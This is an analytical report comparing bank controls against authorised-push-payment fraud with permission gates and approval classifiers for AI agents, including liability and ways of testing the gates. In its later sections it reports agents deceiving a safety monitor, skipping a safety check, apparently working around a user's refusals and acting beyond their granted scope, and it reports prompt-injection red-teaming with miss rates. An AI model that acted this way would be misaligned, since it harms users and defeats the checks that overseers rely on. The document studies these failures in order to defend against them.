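Some other evidence also suggests that payments are getting smaller. Frontier Economics found signs that the rise in scam payments in spring and summer 2025 partly reflected more payments per scam, with fraudsters asking for several small sums instead of one large one. Open Banking (2026), which monitors fraud in payments that customers start through other companies, reports that average losses fell to £676 per case in the first quarter of 2026 as cases became more frequent. However, that could reflect more small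 scams rather than large ones split into smaller payments.

A scam split into several payments is harder to stop if the bank judges each payment alone. Under the earlier stopping rule, if a false stop costs £5 and a hold averts half the scams it catches, a single payment of £2,400 is worth holding when the chance of a scam is above about 1 in 240. If the victim sends ten payments of £240 instead, each is worth holding only when the chance is above 1 in 25, although the total at risk is the same. The bank can correct for this by adding up recent payments to the same payee and estimating what the customer will lose if the series continues.

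### Changing the channel

Fraudsters can also move the victim to a different kind of payment. The UK's refund rules cover Faster Payments and CHAPS, the system for high-value transfers, and only when the money goes to a UK account that the victim doesn't control. Scam losses on several routes outside the rules grew between 2023 and 2025:

| Destination of the payment | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Number, 2023 | Number, 2025 |
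|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts abroad (consumers only) | £21 million | £60 million | 3,200 payments | 11,900 payments |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | about £59 million | about £153 million | 22,000 claims | 52,000 claims |
| Another account at the same bank | £2.6 million | £9.2 million | 1,646 payments | 17,959 payments |

The last row comes directly from UK Finance. Frontier Economics estimated the consumers' share of UK Finance's international total. It also estimated the cryptocurrency figures by scaling up data from 13 firms with a little over half the market, leaving one firm with unusually high losses out of the scaling. The cryptocurrency figures are therefore the least certain.

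These losses can't simply be added to domestic scam losses, because many firms already count payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in their domestic figures. The 21% fall in domestic losses described earlier is therefore net of much of that growth. International losses are counted separately.

Sometimes the victim first moves money to their own account at another bank. Cavaglieri reports that fraudsters call this a "safe account" and may choose a bank they believe has weaker controls. The first bank sees its customer sending money to their own account, and Confirmation of Payee will normally report a match. Only the second bank sees the payment to the fraudster.

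Card fraud that the victim authorised is harder to measure because the industry publishes no figures on it. UK Finance told Which? that it was running pilots to improve its data but couldn't say when it would publish any. The best available measure is complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which received 3,653 about authorised card payments in 2025 across the firms Which? examined and upheld 27% on average. It said complaints about scams using a mix of payment types were still increasing in June 2026. However, complaints lag behind the fraud. Revolut, which had the most complaints, said its cases were historical and its authorised card fraud fell by 35% in 2025.

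Total losses from fraud that victims did not authorise fell slightly, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Over the same period, card losses rose by £44 million, while losses from criminals breaking into online, mobile and telephone banking fell by £48 million.

### How much the refund rules caused

Frontier Economics could not determine how much of the growth in other channels was displacement, because it had no unaffected group of firms for comparison and factors specific to each channel also drove growth.

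The international figures fit displacement best. Losses were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose as domestic losses fell. Tighter checks on UK accounts could have led fraudsters to collect money abroad. But better monitoring of outgoing payments should also have stopped some scams that sent money abroad, so the rules could have raised or lowered the total. The figures also record scams by the date of the claim, so some of the 2025 losses come from earlier payments.

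Cryptocurrency losses fit the displacement explanation less well. They were already rising in 2023, before the regulator had settled the rules. They grew faster during the months of preparation in 2024 and fell slightly after the rules took effect, although the number of cases kept rising. Some displacement could have started early, because banks strengthened their controls before the deadline, but wider use of cryptocurrency would also have produced more scams.

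Banks' own priorities may have mattered too. Several firms said work on APP fraud had taken staff and money away from fighting other types of fraud, but many others said their new monitoring also helped against those types.

Frontier nevertheless judged the policy's net effect positive. Domestic losses fell by £73 million a year and international losses rose by £39 million. Even if the rules caused all of the international rise, combined losses still fell by £34 million.

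The result is much closer to break-even once firms' extra costs are included. The earlier range, from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain, is based on the policy having caused the entire £39 million international rise, but it also includes £18 million for a fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. Without that £18 million, the policy would have a net cost of £10 million to £22 million. On the measured figures alone, it would break even if it caused between 44% and 74% of the international rise, depending on the cost estimate used.

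Frontier leans towards a net benefit because fraud would probably have grown without the policy, while its calculation assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level. There is some support for this in UK Finance's publication, where BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reports that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. But Frontier left out any cryptocurrency fraud that the policy displaced and the cost of friction to customers. A net benefit is plausible, but it depends on how much fraud there would have been without the policy, which nobody could observe.

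### Following the money

However the victim pays, the fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money. A network of mule accounts lets the fraudster replace an account when a bank closes it and pass money on before anyone can trace it. Banks use the term "second-generation mule" for an account that receives money from another mule instead of from the victim.

UK Finance, citing its members' data, says 12,438 mules were disrupted in 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many remained, and closing an account may achieve little if its owner can open another. A small payment firm told Frontier Economics that the problem was "endless" because suspected fraudsters it blocked in its own systems came back through accounts at other institutions.

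Controls on receiving accounts have improved since 2023. Some firms now use machine learning to reject suspicious account applicants, and others buy information about which accounts scammers use from companies that pose as victims. The rules made the receiving bank pay half of each refund, which gave it a new reason to improve these controls.

Frontier Economics found that before the policy, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest. The five worst then cut their rates by 52% to 94%. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, but the cuts are large enough to suggest that weak receiving banks were an important part of the problem.

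Banks have to trace the money quickly. UK banks share a platform that lets the victim's bank open a case immediately and alert the bank that received the money. The refund rules also give the victim's bank two hours to notify the receiving bank, a deadline that one industry representative said had helped "a little bit".

Even so, sending firms recovered only the 16% of claim value mentioned earlier, with large differences between types of firm:

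| Sending firm | Share of claim value recovered | Claims with any money recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Large, already in the voluntary refund code | 19% | 33% |
| Smaller, already in the code | 5–6% | 16% |
| Medium or large, outside the code | 11% | 17% |
| Small, outside the code | 5–6% | 23% |
| All | 16% | 28% |

Frontier suggests that larger firms may be quicker to detect fraud and contact the receiving bank. It has no recovery figures from before the rules, so it cannot tell whether recovery improved.

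Sharing data more widely could help find linked accounts, but a firm gains little until most others take part, and small firms may pay proportionally more to join. Members of UK Finance's intelligence unit shared more than 929,000 records in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million. Those savings equal less than 1% of the £576 million lost to APP scams that year.

Information from outside banking may be more useful because it can arrive before the victim pays. Some banks now receive real-time signals from mobile networks, which may help them identify scams. In a trial with a large online platform, shared intelligence increased detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

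### A persuaded user will approve an agent's action

In the card scam, the fraudster tells the victim that approval will block a payment. A very similar deception can work with agents. If the email with the forged hosting invoice has told the developer to expect a new account number, a prompt showing that number will seem to confirm that the email was genuine.

The evidence from agents is indirect because the user studies had no attacker trying to persuade participants. Yan's participants still approved at least 40% of overreach prompts under every permission design. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different from what they expected. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Fraudsters create that kind of time pressure on purpose, so a user under attack would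 probably do no better than these people.

A false explanation can mislead software as well as bank staff. When staff ask a coached customer what a payment is for, the customer gives the fraudster's version. Anthropic's monitor was similarly misled about the agent that published a malicious package, because it accepted the agent's written claim that everything was simulated. A control should therefore rely on facts it can look up, and the more serious the action, the less weight it should give the agent's reasons.

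### Small steps add up

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look minor, even if nobody planned it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited a project's introductory document. All of these changes were within the permissions the users had granted, so a control that checked only permissions would have allowed them.

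The malicious package incident was more serious but had a similar structure. Agents also open accounts for legitimate reasons, so the agent's intention became clear only when a reader considered its attempts to get an account alongside the package it planned to upload.

The bank's remedy of adding up payments also works for agents. If an office agent may spend up to £50 per purchase without asking, twenty purchases could cost £1,000, so the limit should apply to the day's total as well as to each purchase. For files, the control could count the projects a job has changed and prompt the user when the agent enters a second one.

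A harness can record every action in a job, while a bank sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts. But the harness loses this advantage if it restarts its count of actions with each new session, or keeps separate counts for agents working on the same files. It has to keep one record of what is done with the user's money or data, across all sessions and agents.

### Moving to a tool or model without the control

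One way displacement carries over to agents is that, within a job, an action can go through a tool the control doesn't cover, such as the terminal in Summer Yue's case. That case involved no attacker, and the agent had no need to evade anything.

A malicious user can switch to a different model. Several of the small phone agents mentioned earlier never refused a harmful task, and someone running an open model on their own machine also decides which checks to run on it. A bank is in a stronger position because a fraudster who wants a customer's money has to get it out of the bank that holds it. Interruptions in one company's agent therefore protect its users against mistakes and hijacking better than they restrain malicious users.

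The banks' experience also shows why developers should be careful about claiming success. UK Finance spotted the rise in international scams because it counts losses across several types of payment, but its figures still left out authorised card fraud. A developer that sees harmful actions fall in its own product can't tell whether the misuse stopped or moved elsewhere. Within one organisation, security staff can at least compare all the tools that reach the same data, including any that employees use without permission checks.

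### When a blocked agent tries something else

A fraudster looks for another route to get the money, and an agent may do the same just to finish its task. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had been debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The practitioner refused several of the agent's requests, and after a while it stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner thought it had found a way around the refusals.

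Salerno and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a breach. The agent may have found a permitted way to do the job, which a harness is meant to encourage when it lets an agent continue after a denial. The practitioner couldn't tell which had happened. This is one person's account, without a log of the agent's actions, but it is consistent with the incident in which another agent retried a software release with an option that skipped the safety check.

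Much of the problem is that "no" can mean two things. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to that file, or to any action that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify which they mean. If the developer refuses to let the agent delete shared branches, the prompt could include an option to protect everything on the shared server for the rest of the job. The gate could then apply that decision to every tool, and the harness could pass it on to the agent.

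Explaining the boundary is more useful with an agent than with a fraudster. A bank that tells fraudsters why it stopped a payment helps them plan the next one. An agent that has misunderstood its task may comply once it is told the boundary, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's replays whenever the operator explicitly forbade access. This doesn't apply to an agent following an attacker's instructions.

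An agent can also adapt much faster than a fraudster, often in its next action, so designers can't rely on updating the control after the first attempt, as a bank might. But the harness processes both attempts, so it can treat a denial as evidence and stop a similar action later in the same job at a lower probability of harm.

### What agents lack

Mule networks have no general counterpart in agents. If an agent makes a payment, the money still has to reach an account, and the receiving bank's controls apply as usual. A deletion has no recipient. When data leaks, there is no receiving bank with a duty to check it, and returning a copy doesn't remove the ones the recipient has kept.

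In the incidents described earlier, the closest thing to a receiving-side control was PyPI's removal of the malicious package, which came too late for machines that had already installed it. Banks recover little of the money lost to fraud, even with shared procedures, a dedicated platform and a financial reason to act. None of these exist for most of an agent's effects, so its designer should expect to recover less and put more protection before the action.

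## Who may release a held action and who pays for a mistake

Someone has to decide when to lift a hold. If the gate holds the £2,400 payment because the invoice shows a new account number, but the developer can release it with one tap, the hold gives little more protection than a confirmation prompt. Someone also has to bear the cost of a wrong decision, and whoever expects to pay has a reason to build better controls.

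### Six possible deciders

| Decider | At a bank | With an agent | The wrong choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The customer answers a warning or a phone call | The developer answers a prompt | Somebody has deceived the user, or the prompt hides the effect |
| A trusted third person | A relative the customer has named | The colleague whose work is on the branch | The third person is the thief, or knows no more than the user |
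| Specialist staff | A fraud investigator | A security team | There are thousands of small actions, or the answer depends on what the user meant |
| An administrator | The manager who approves a company's large payments | Whoever sets an organisation's rules for its agents | The decision turns on details of a job the administrator has never seen |
| An automatic reviewer | A risk-scoring system | An action classifier | The deciding fact is missing from its records, or a single miss would be disastrous |
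| A public authority | The police, in Singapore | A regulator that can act against a product | The job needs an answer within minutes |

Who should decide whether to release a held action depends on what is in doubt. Only the developer knows which branches they meant, but their opinion about who owns an account is weak evidence, because it may come from the forged email. A deceived customer is a poor judge of their own payment for the same reason.

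Different people can hold the power to cancel a held action and the power to release it. A mistaken cancellation usually causes a delay, while a mistaken release can lose the whole payment. The developer could be allowed to cancel the £2,400 payment at any time, while the gate releases it only after the hosting firm has confirmed the account. A second employee who has not read the email should phone the firm, because the developer might ring the number in the forged email and honestly report that the account was genuine.

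Users can also decide before anyone is deceiving them. Singapore's banks let customers lock part of their savings, and by the end of June 2026 about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. An agent's user could similarly set a fixed rule against paying new accounts, although most of Yan's participants preferred a prompt to an outright ban.

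Singapore's state pension fund also lets members name up to two trusted contacts, who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. A contact may spot a scam this way, but the notification gives them no power to stop the payment.

### When the victim refuses to believe it

Some victims go on paying after their bank, their family and the police have told them they are being scammed. Singapore passed a law for these cases in January 2025, and it took effect that July. Police can order banks to restrict a person's accounts if they judge that the person is likely to send money to a scammer, or to withdraw cash or borrow for one. The police consider whether the person has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

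An order suspends the person's bank accounts, cash machine access and credit, but still allows withdrawals for living expenses. It lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The government described the orders as a last resort. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* gives the example of a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

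Police have rarely used the power, issuing only 18 orders in the law's first year, which ended on 30 June 2026. In the last six months of that year, the Singapore Police Force recorded 16,821 scams, and in about 13,600 of them the victims made the transfers themselves.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that nine of the first 12 orders were still in force in mid-February. Police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer. The other two had expired after all five extensions, so those people regained control of their money whether or not they had accepted that they were being scammed.

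Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. A member of parliament had asked about gentler restrictions, such as a limit on transactions or an exception for regular bills. The banks replied that these would need significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritise them. Designers of agent controls can avoid this problem by separating an agent's permissions from the start. An agent under suspicion could then keep reading files and paying known suppliers while payments to new accounts stay blocked.

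Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but 18 orders can't explain much of that drop. The power to issue orders may also help officers persuade people without one, as the power to hold withdrawals seems to have done in Alabama, and a count of orders would miss those cases.

A restriction order protects the person whose account it restricts, but police who disable an account they suspect a scammer is using harm the account holder to protect other people. Singapore gave its police wider powers of this kind in September 2026. CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026) reports that members of parliament worried during the debate that innocent people could lose access to their accounts. A public authority is a poor choice to make this decision when its evidence is weak and the account holder cannot appeal quickly.

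### How Britain divides the loss

Under the UK's refund rules, a bank must normally refund the victim of an APP scam within five business days, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. The rules cover individuals, charities and very small businesses. If the developer's company qualifies and pays £2,400 on a forged invoice, its bank and the receiving firm each bear £1,200. The compulsory refund stops at £85,000 a claim, so a victim who loses £100,000 would bear £15,000 unless the bank chose to pay more. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below the limit, according to Frontier Economics.

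Before October 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own guarantee. The firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, so a bank could host a money mule's account without bearing any of the loss, even if it was the firm best placed to notice the mule.

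The new rules changed that for every receiving firm, and most of all for those that received the most stolen money. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud made the cuts of 52% to 94% described earlier. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some firms made no cut. The firms with the largest new bills therefore improved the most, as we would expect if liability drove the controls.

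The interviews are consistent with this. One firm that had not usually refunded its customers called the requirement "the main driver behind the investment". A firm already in the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that without the new rules it would not have made major changes to its mule controls while another large programme was under way. Code members mostly described refinements to their controls on outgoing scams, which they already refunded.

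From October 2023 the regulator published each large bank's fraud and refund figures. This exposed poor performers to bad publicity but had no direct financial cost. Most of the people Frontier interviewed mentioned the published figures only when prompted, and firms used them mainly to compare themselves with others.

This evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from liability. Firms outside the code often had less developed controls and may have been catching up anyway, and firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve by chance. Customers of different firms are also still treated unequally under the liability rules. Since the rules began, individual firms have refunded between 21% and 94% of their customers' losses, although some of that range comes from payments outside the rules and differences in record-keeping.

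The American laws on suspicious withdrawals did not require any holds, but reports of abuse still fell. Advisers there already had reasons to protect their clients but had lacked permission to act. Liability is most useful in cases like that of the British receiving banks, which could have acted but had little reason to.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Critics of the refund rules feared that customers would ignore warnings if they knew they would get their money back. The rules allow for this by letting a firm refuse a refund if the customer showed too little caution, for example by disregarding a warning, and deduct up to £100 from each claim. A firm can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

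Firms have rejected only about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, for lack of caution. These figures depend as much on how banks apply the test as on how customers behave. Firms told Frontier Economics that they find the test hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others never used it. The share of claimants judged vulnerable also varied between firms, from 2% to 38%.

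Awareness of the policy is better evidence of its effect on caution. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the rest couldn't have become less careful because of it. Any effect must therefore have been small so far, but it could grow as more people learn about the rules. The Payment Systems Regulator accurately reports no evidence of reckless behaviour by consumers, but we can infer little from that about how they would behave if most of them expected a refund.

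False claims also look rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded that the customer had invented the scam, though a few firms suspect more false claims than they can prove.

Moral hazard could be stronger with agents than with bank payments. A business that buys an agent can read in its contract who pays for mistakes, and a developer can switch off the permission checks, as some already do without any promise of a refund. But a supplier can easily record whether the checks were on, while a bank has to argue about how carefully a customer read a warning. Compensation for an agent's mistakes could therefore depend on keeping the checks on.

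### What the law requires of agents

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

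For an agent, a stop button that keeps the model from writing but lets tool calls it has already issued keep running would be a doubtful way to comply with Article 14. The article also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. It does not require a person to approve each action beforehand. Its closest requirement is that two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

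None of this applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

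The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but for some products it allows the Commission to limit the article's application where other EU law protects people equally well (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Many agents may never come under the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, so the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to them. Deleting branches and paying a hosting bill are not among the high-risk uses. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Arthur Cox, another law firm, says that adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category.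 The supplier of a recruitment agent therefore could not avoid the duties by adding a confirmation prompt.

The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that suppliers start by listing all the agent's external actions. A designer needs the same list to make sure that every action on it passes through a gate.

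### Who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong account

Article 14 covers the ability to stop a system but does not settle who pays when nobody stops it. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), lists liability among the unresolved questions. Payment systems expect an explicit instruction from a person or institution, but an agent's user may give only a goal and some limits, such as buying a new book at the best price once it appears. The agent then chooses the shop and the time. The law firm Steptoe notes that liability under EU law usually depends on clearly defined roles, which agents blur.

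The British rules were not written with agents in mind, but their definitions suggest how much could turn on the details. If the developer's company is small enough to qualify, the £2,400 might be lost in four ways:

| What happened | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The developer believed the forged invoice and approved the payment | The sending and receiving firms, half each |
| The agent accepted the forged invoice and paid it under a standing permission | Unclear, because the fraudster deceived the software and the developer never saw the payment |
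| The agent paid the genuine hosting firm twice | The company, unless the hosting firm returns the money or a contract makes somebody else pay |
| An attacker took over the agent and made a payment the developer had never allowed | Possibly the developer's bank, if the payment counts as unauthorised |

The refund rules don't make the agent's supplier pay in any of these cases, even if its gate failed to act on a changed account number. Any claim against the supplier would have to be based on a contract or on other law.

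The argument for making suppliers liable is that they decide whether the gate exists, which facts it looks up and whether it is on by default. Users can't inspect most of this. A supplier can also add an account check for all its customers at once. The experience of British receiving banks suggests that a firm in this position improves its controls faster when it shares the loss.

The main argument against making the supplier liable is that a supplier who pays for misses but not for false stops will interrupt too much. In the earlier example, with a false stop costing £5, the £2,400 payment was worth holding when the chance of fraud exceeded about 1 in 240. A supplier who bears the whole fraud loss but only 50p of that £5 will hold the payment when the chance exceeds about 1 in 2,400, so users would face many more interruptions than they would choose. A supplier with no liability may instead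 let too much through.

Control over an agent is also often divided, since one company may make the model, another the harness and a third the payment tool, while the user decides what to connect and which checks to leave on. British payment scams can involve several companies too, and some people told Frontier Economics that the rules have a gap because they make payment firms pay, but not the online platforms and phone companies through which many scams begin. Liability can also be a heavy burden for particular firms. At one British firm, refund costs rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of revenue, although the Payment Systems Regulator has seen no firm leave the market.

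The case for supplier liability is strongest for payments, where the loss has a definite amount. If the supplier runs the gate, the user has left the checks on, and the gate releases a payment despite a warning sign it could have checked, the supplier should bear at least part of the loss. A limit per claim would keep a single mistake from ruining a small supplier. A user who has switched the checks off should bear the loss. Such a rule is much harder to write for deleted work, because the value of a colleague's unfinished branch is hard to estimate.

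## Testing whether the interruptions work

A supplier that has to pay for harmful actions the control misses needs to know how many it misses. A designer can plant dangerous actions to see whether the control stops them, read a sample of the actions it allowed, review the ones it stopped, and count the harm that reaches real users. Each test has gaps that another can partly fill.

### Planting dangerous actions

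Harmful actions are too rare in ordinary work to wait for, so a tester can insert known ones and count how many get through. Anthropic did this by replacing the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. *CodeIPI*, a public test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, plants fake secrets in a sealed environment and runs 35 samples containing injected instructions alongside 10 harmless ones.

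The harmless samples are necessary because a control that blocked everything would catch every planted action. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison much stricter in *Shall We Approve?*. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a "safe twin", in which the user makes the same request and the agent runs the same command, but the tool does no damage.

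| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that reads the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also shown what the command did in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The third approver looks good if we count only harm, but it mostly blocked anything it could not inspect. The system carries out the trial run in a copy of the workspace with no network access, and discards the result if the approver rejects it. Wu and colleagues built this system themselves. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so their figures for auto mode may not hold for the product Anthropic sells.

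Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted failures in recordings of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, along with recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and where data was going. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

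On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had previously missed 12% of the attacks in this set too, it would now miss just under 8%, so most of the improvement probably carries over to new attacks. Neither company's account gives the number of attacks. Apollo hopes to run more of these campaigns for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in working well with them.

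Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a control should step in when an agent introduces a risky change, or when the change runs or is published. The answer affects how to score such a test. Suppose an agent writes a script that leaks a password at step 10 and runs it at step 30. A control that blocks step 30 prevents the leak, but a tester who scores only step 10 will record a miss. The tester should therefore decide beforehand the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

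Tests with planted actions can't measure how often harm happens in real use, or whether a control would catch kinds of harm nobody thought to plant. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test injected instructions. The company ran each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen 10 times per model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

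This is a good result for the models, but it is weak evidence about auto mode, because there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about 2 of 2,160 attempts.

The same evaluation also tested a competitor's product, and those results are better evidence about interruption. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time (about 137 attacks) when the model had full access, but 5.83% of the time (about 42) with the automatic reviewer in Codex. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

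Some risk could also remain even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were all independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike, and counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises that upper limit to about 4%.

The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the current one. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an independent researcher has since reported successful attacks on auto mode, though in only a handful of runs. That is enough to show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. In a few runs, according to Willison (2026), auto mode even blocked the agent's attempt to clean up afterwards.

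### Deciding what counts as a miss

Independent tests of overreach have found much higher miss rates than the 17% Anthropic reported at launch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old jobs without saying which ones. Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions and stopped 19.8% of the safe ones. Even counting only the actions its classifier judged, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones.

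Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic measured overreach in its employees' ordinary work. The benchmark from Ji and colleagues puts permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so it measures how the control performs near the boundary between them, not how often users get near it.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the high rates came mainly from actions that broke unstated rules. They ran the same requests on newer versions of three products, whose checkers missed between 54% (Claude Code) and 93% (Codex) of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read.

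In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this rule. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker let it. When the researchers added the rule to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

When the permitted scope was stated, the three checkers missed 8% to 26% of the recorded actions, and their false stop rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. The agents also behaved better, attempting no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated. The researchers wrote the scope statements from the answer key, which made them more complete than a real user's instructions usually are.

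A tester should therefore report which rules the control was given. Failing to catch a breach of one of those rules is a fault in the control, but if the rule was never provided, the remedy is a clearer request or a question to the user.

A single test run is also unreliable when it covers few cases. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

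### Reading what the control allowed and stopped

Reviewers can look for misses in real work by reading a sample of the actions that the control allowed, but a random sample is inefficient. In the earlier example, with 10 harmful actions in 10,000 and a 17% miss rate, fewer than 2 of the roughly 9,950 allowed actions are harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would find no harmful actions about five times in six.

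Even if a sample of 1,000 actions contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which is more than the share of all actions that are harmful in this example. It is better to sample deletions, payments and messages more heavily, then weight the results by how common each kind of action is. This still overlooks harm caused by several actions together, so reviewers should also read some whole sessions.

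Stopped actions are easier to review because there are only about 48 in the same 10,000. The reviewer has to know what the user wanted, so it is usually best to ask the user soon after the stop. This review can't show what happened as a result of the stop, such as whether the user abandoned the task or switched the control off.

Testers should always do both reviews, as an experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates. They replaced Claude Code's checker with a stronger model, which refused every one of the 197 requests for a reasoned second opinion. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so misses appeared to fall from 10 in 24 to 1. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false stops rose from 23 to 134.

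If a model does the reviewing, a person should check a sample of its judgements. Ji and colleagues had a person re-label 50 actions, and the person's labels matched the model's for 44 of them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, relied on one human adjudicator but published the raw messages and worksheets so that anyone could rate them again.

### Counting harm in real sessions

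None of these tests measures how much harm users suffer. The closest evidence for Claude Code is Anthropic's comparison, mentioned earlier, of sessions already flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

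Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose it flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the classifier's blocks attracted attention. Serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode's advantage disappears if its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

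Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If they follow this advice, manual sessions will more often involve systems where serious harm is possible, and the manual group will look worse even if its users are careful. The bias could also go the other way, since people may use auto mode for long jobs that give an agent more chances to do damage.

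The third problem is that the grader, a model, judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which is very close to the question the classifier had already answered. If the grader shared the classifier's tendency to treat vague requests as permission, it would count some of the classifier's misses as requested actions and leave them out of the 2.4%. People's mistaken approvals may not follow that pattern, so the error could make auto mode look safer than it is.

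Assigning users to a mode at random would solve the second problem. It would be easier to use the timing of the rollout, much as the American study of suspicious withdrawals used the timing of state laws. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 but stayed optional at first for enterprise customers. Anthropic could compare how harm changed in the two groups, counting all sessions in each. People could also grade a random sample of sessions without being told which mode the user had chosen.

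### Dates and channels

Banks can misjudge new controls if they count scams by the date of the report. Victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to report them, according to Frontier Economics, so the count will include scams that happened before the controls were introduced. Frontier and UK Finance reported opposite trends largely because they dated scams differently.

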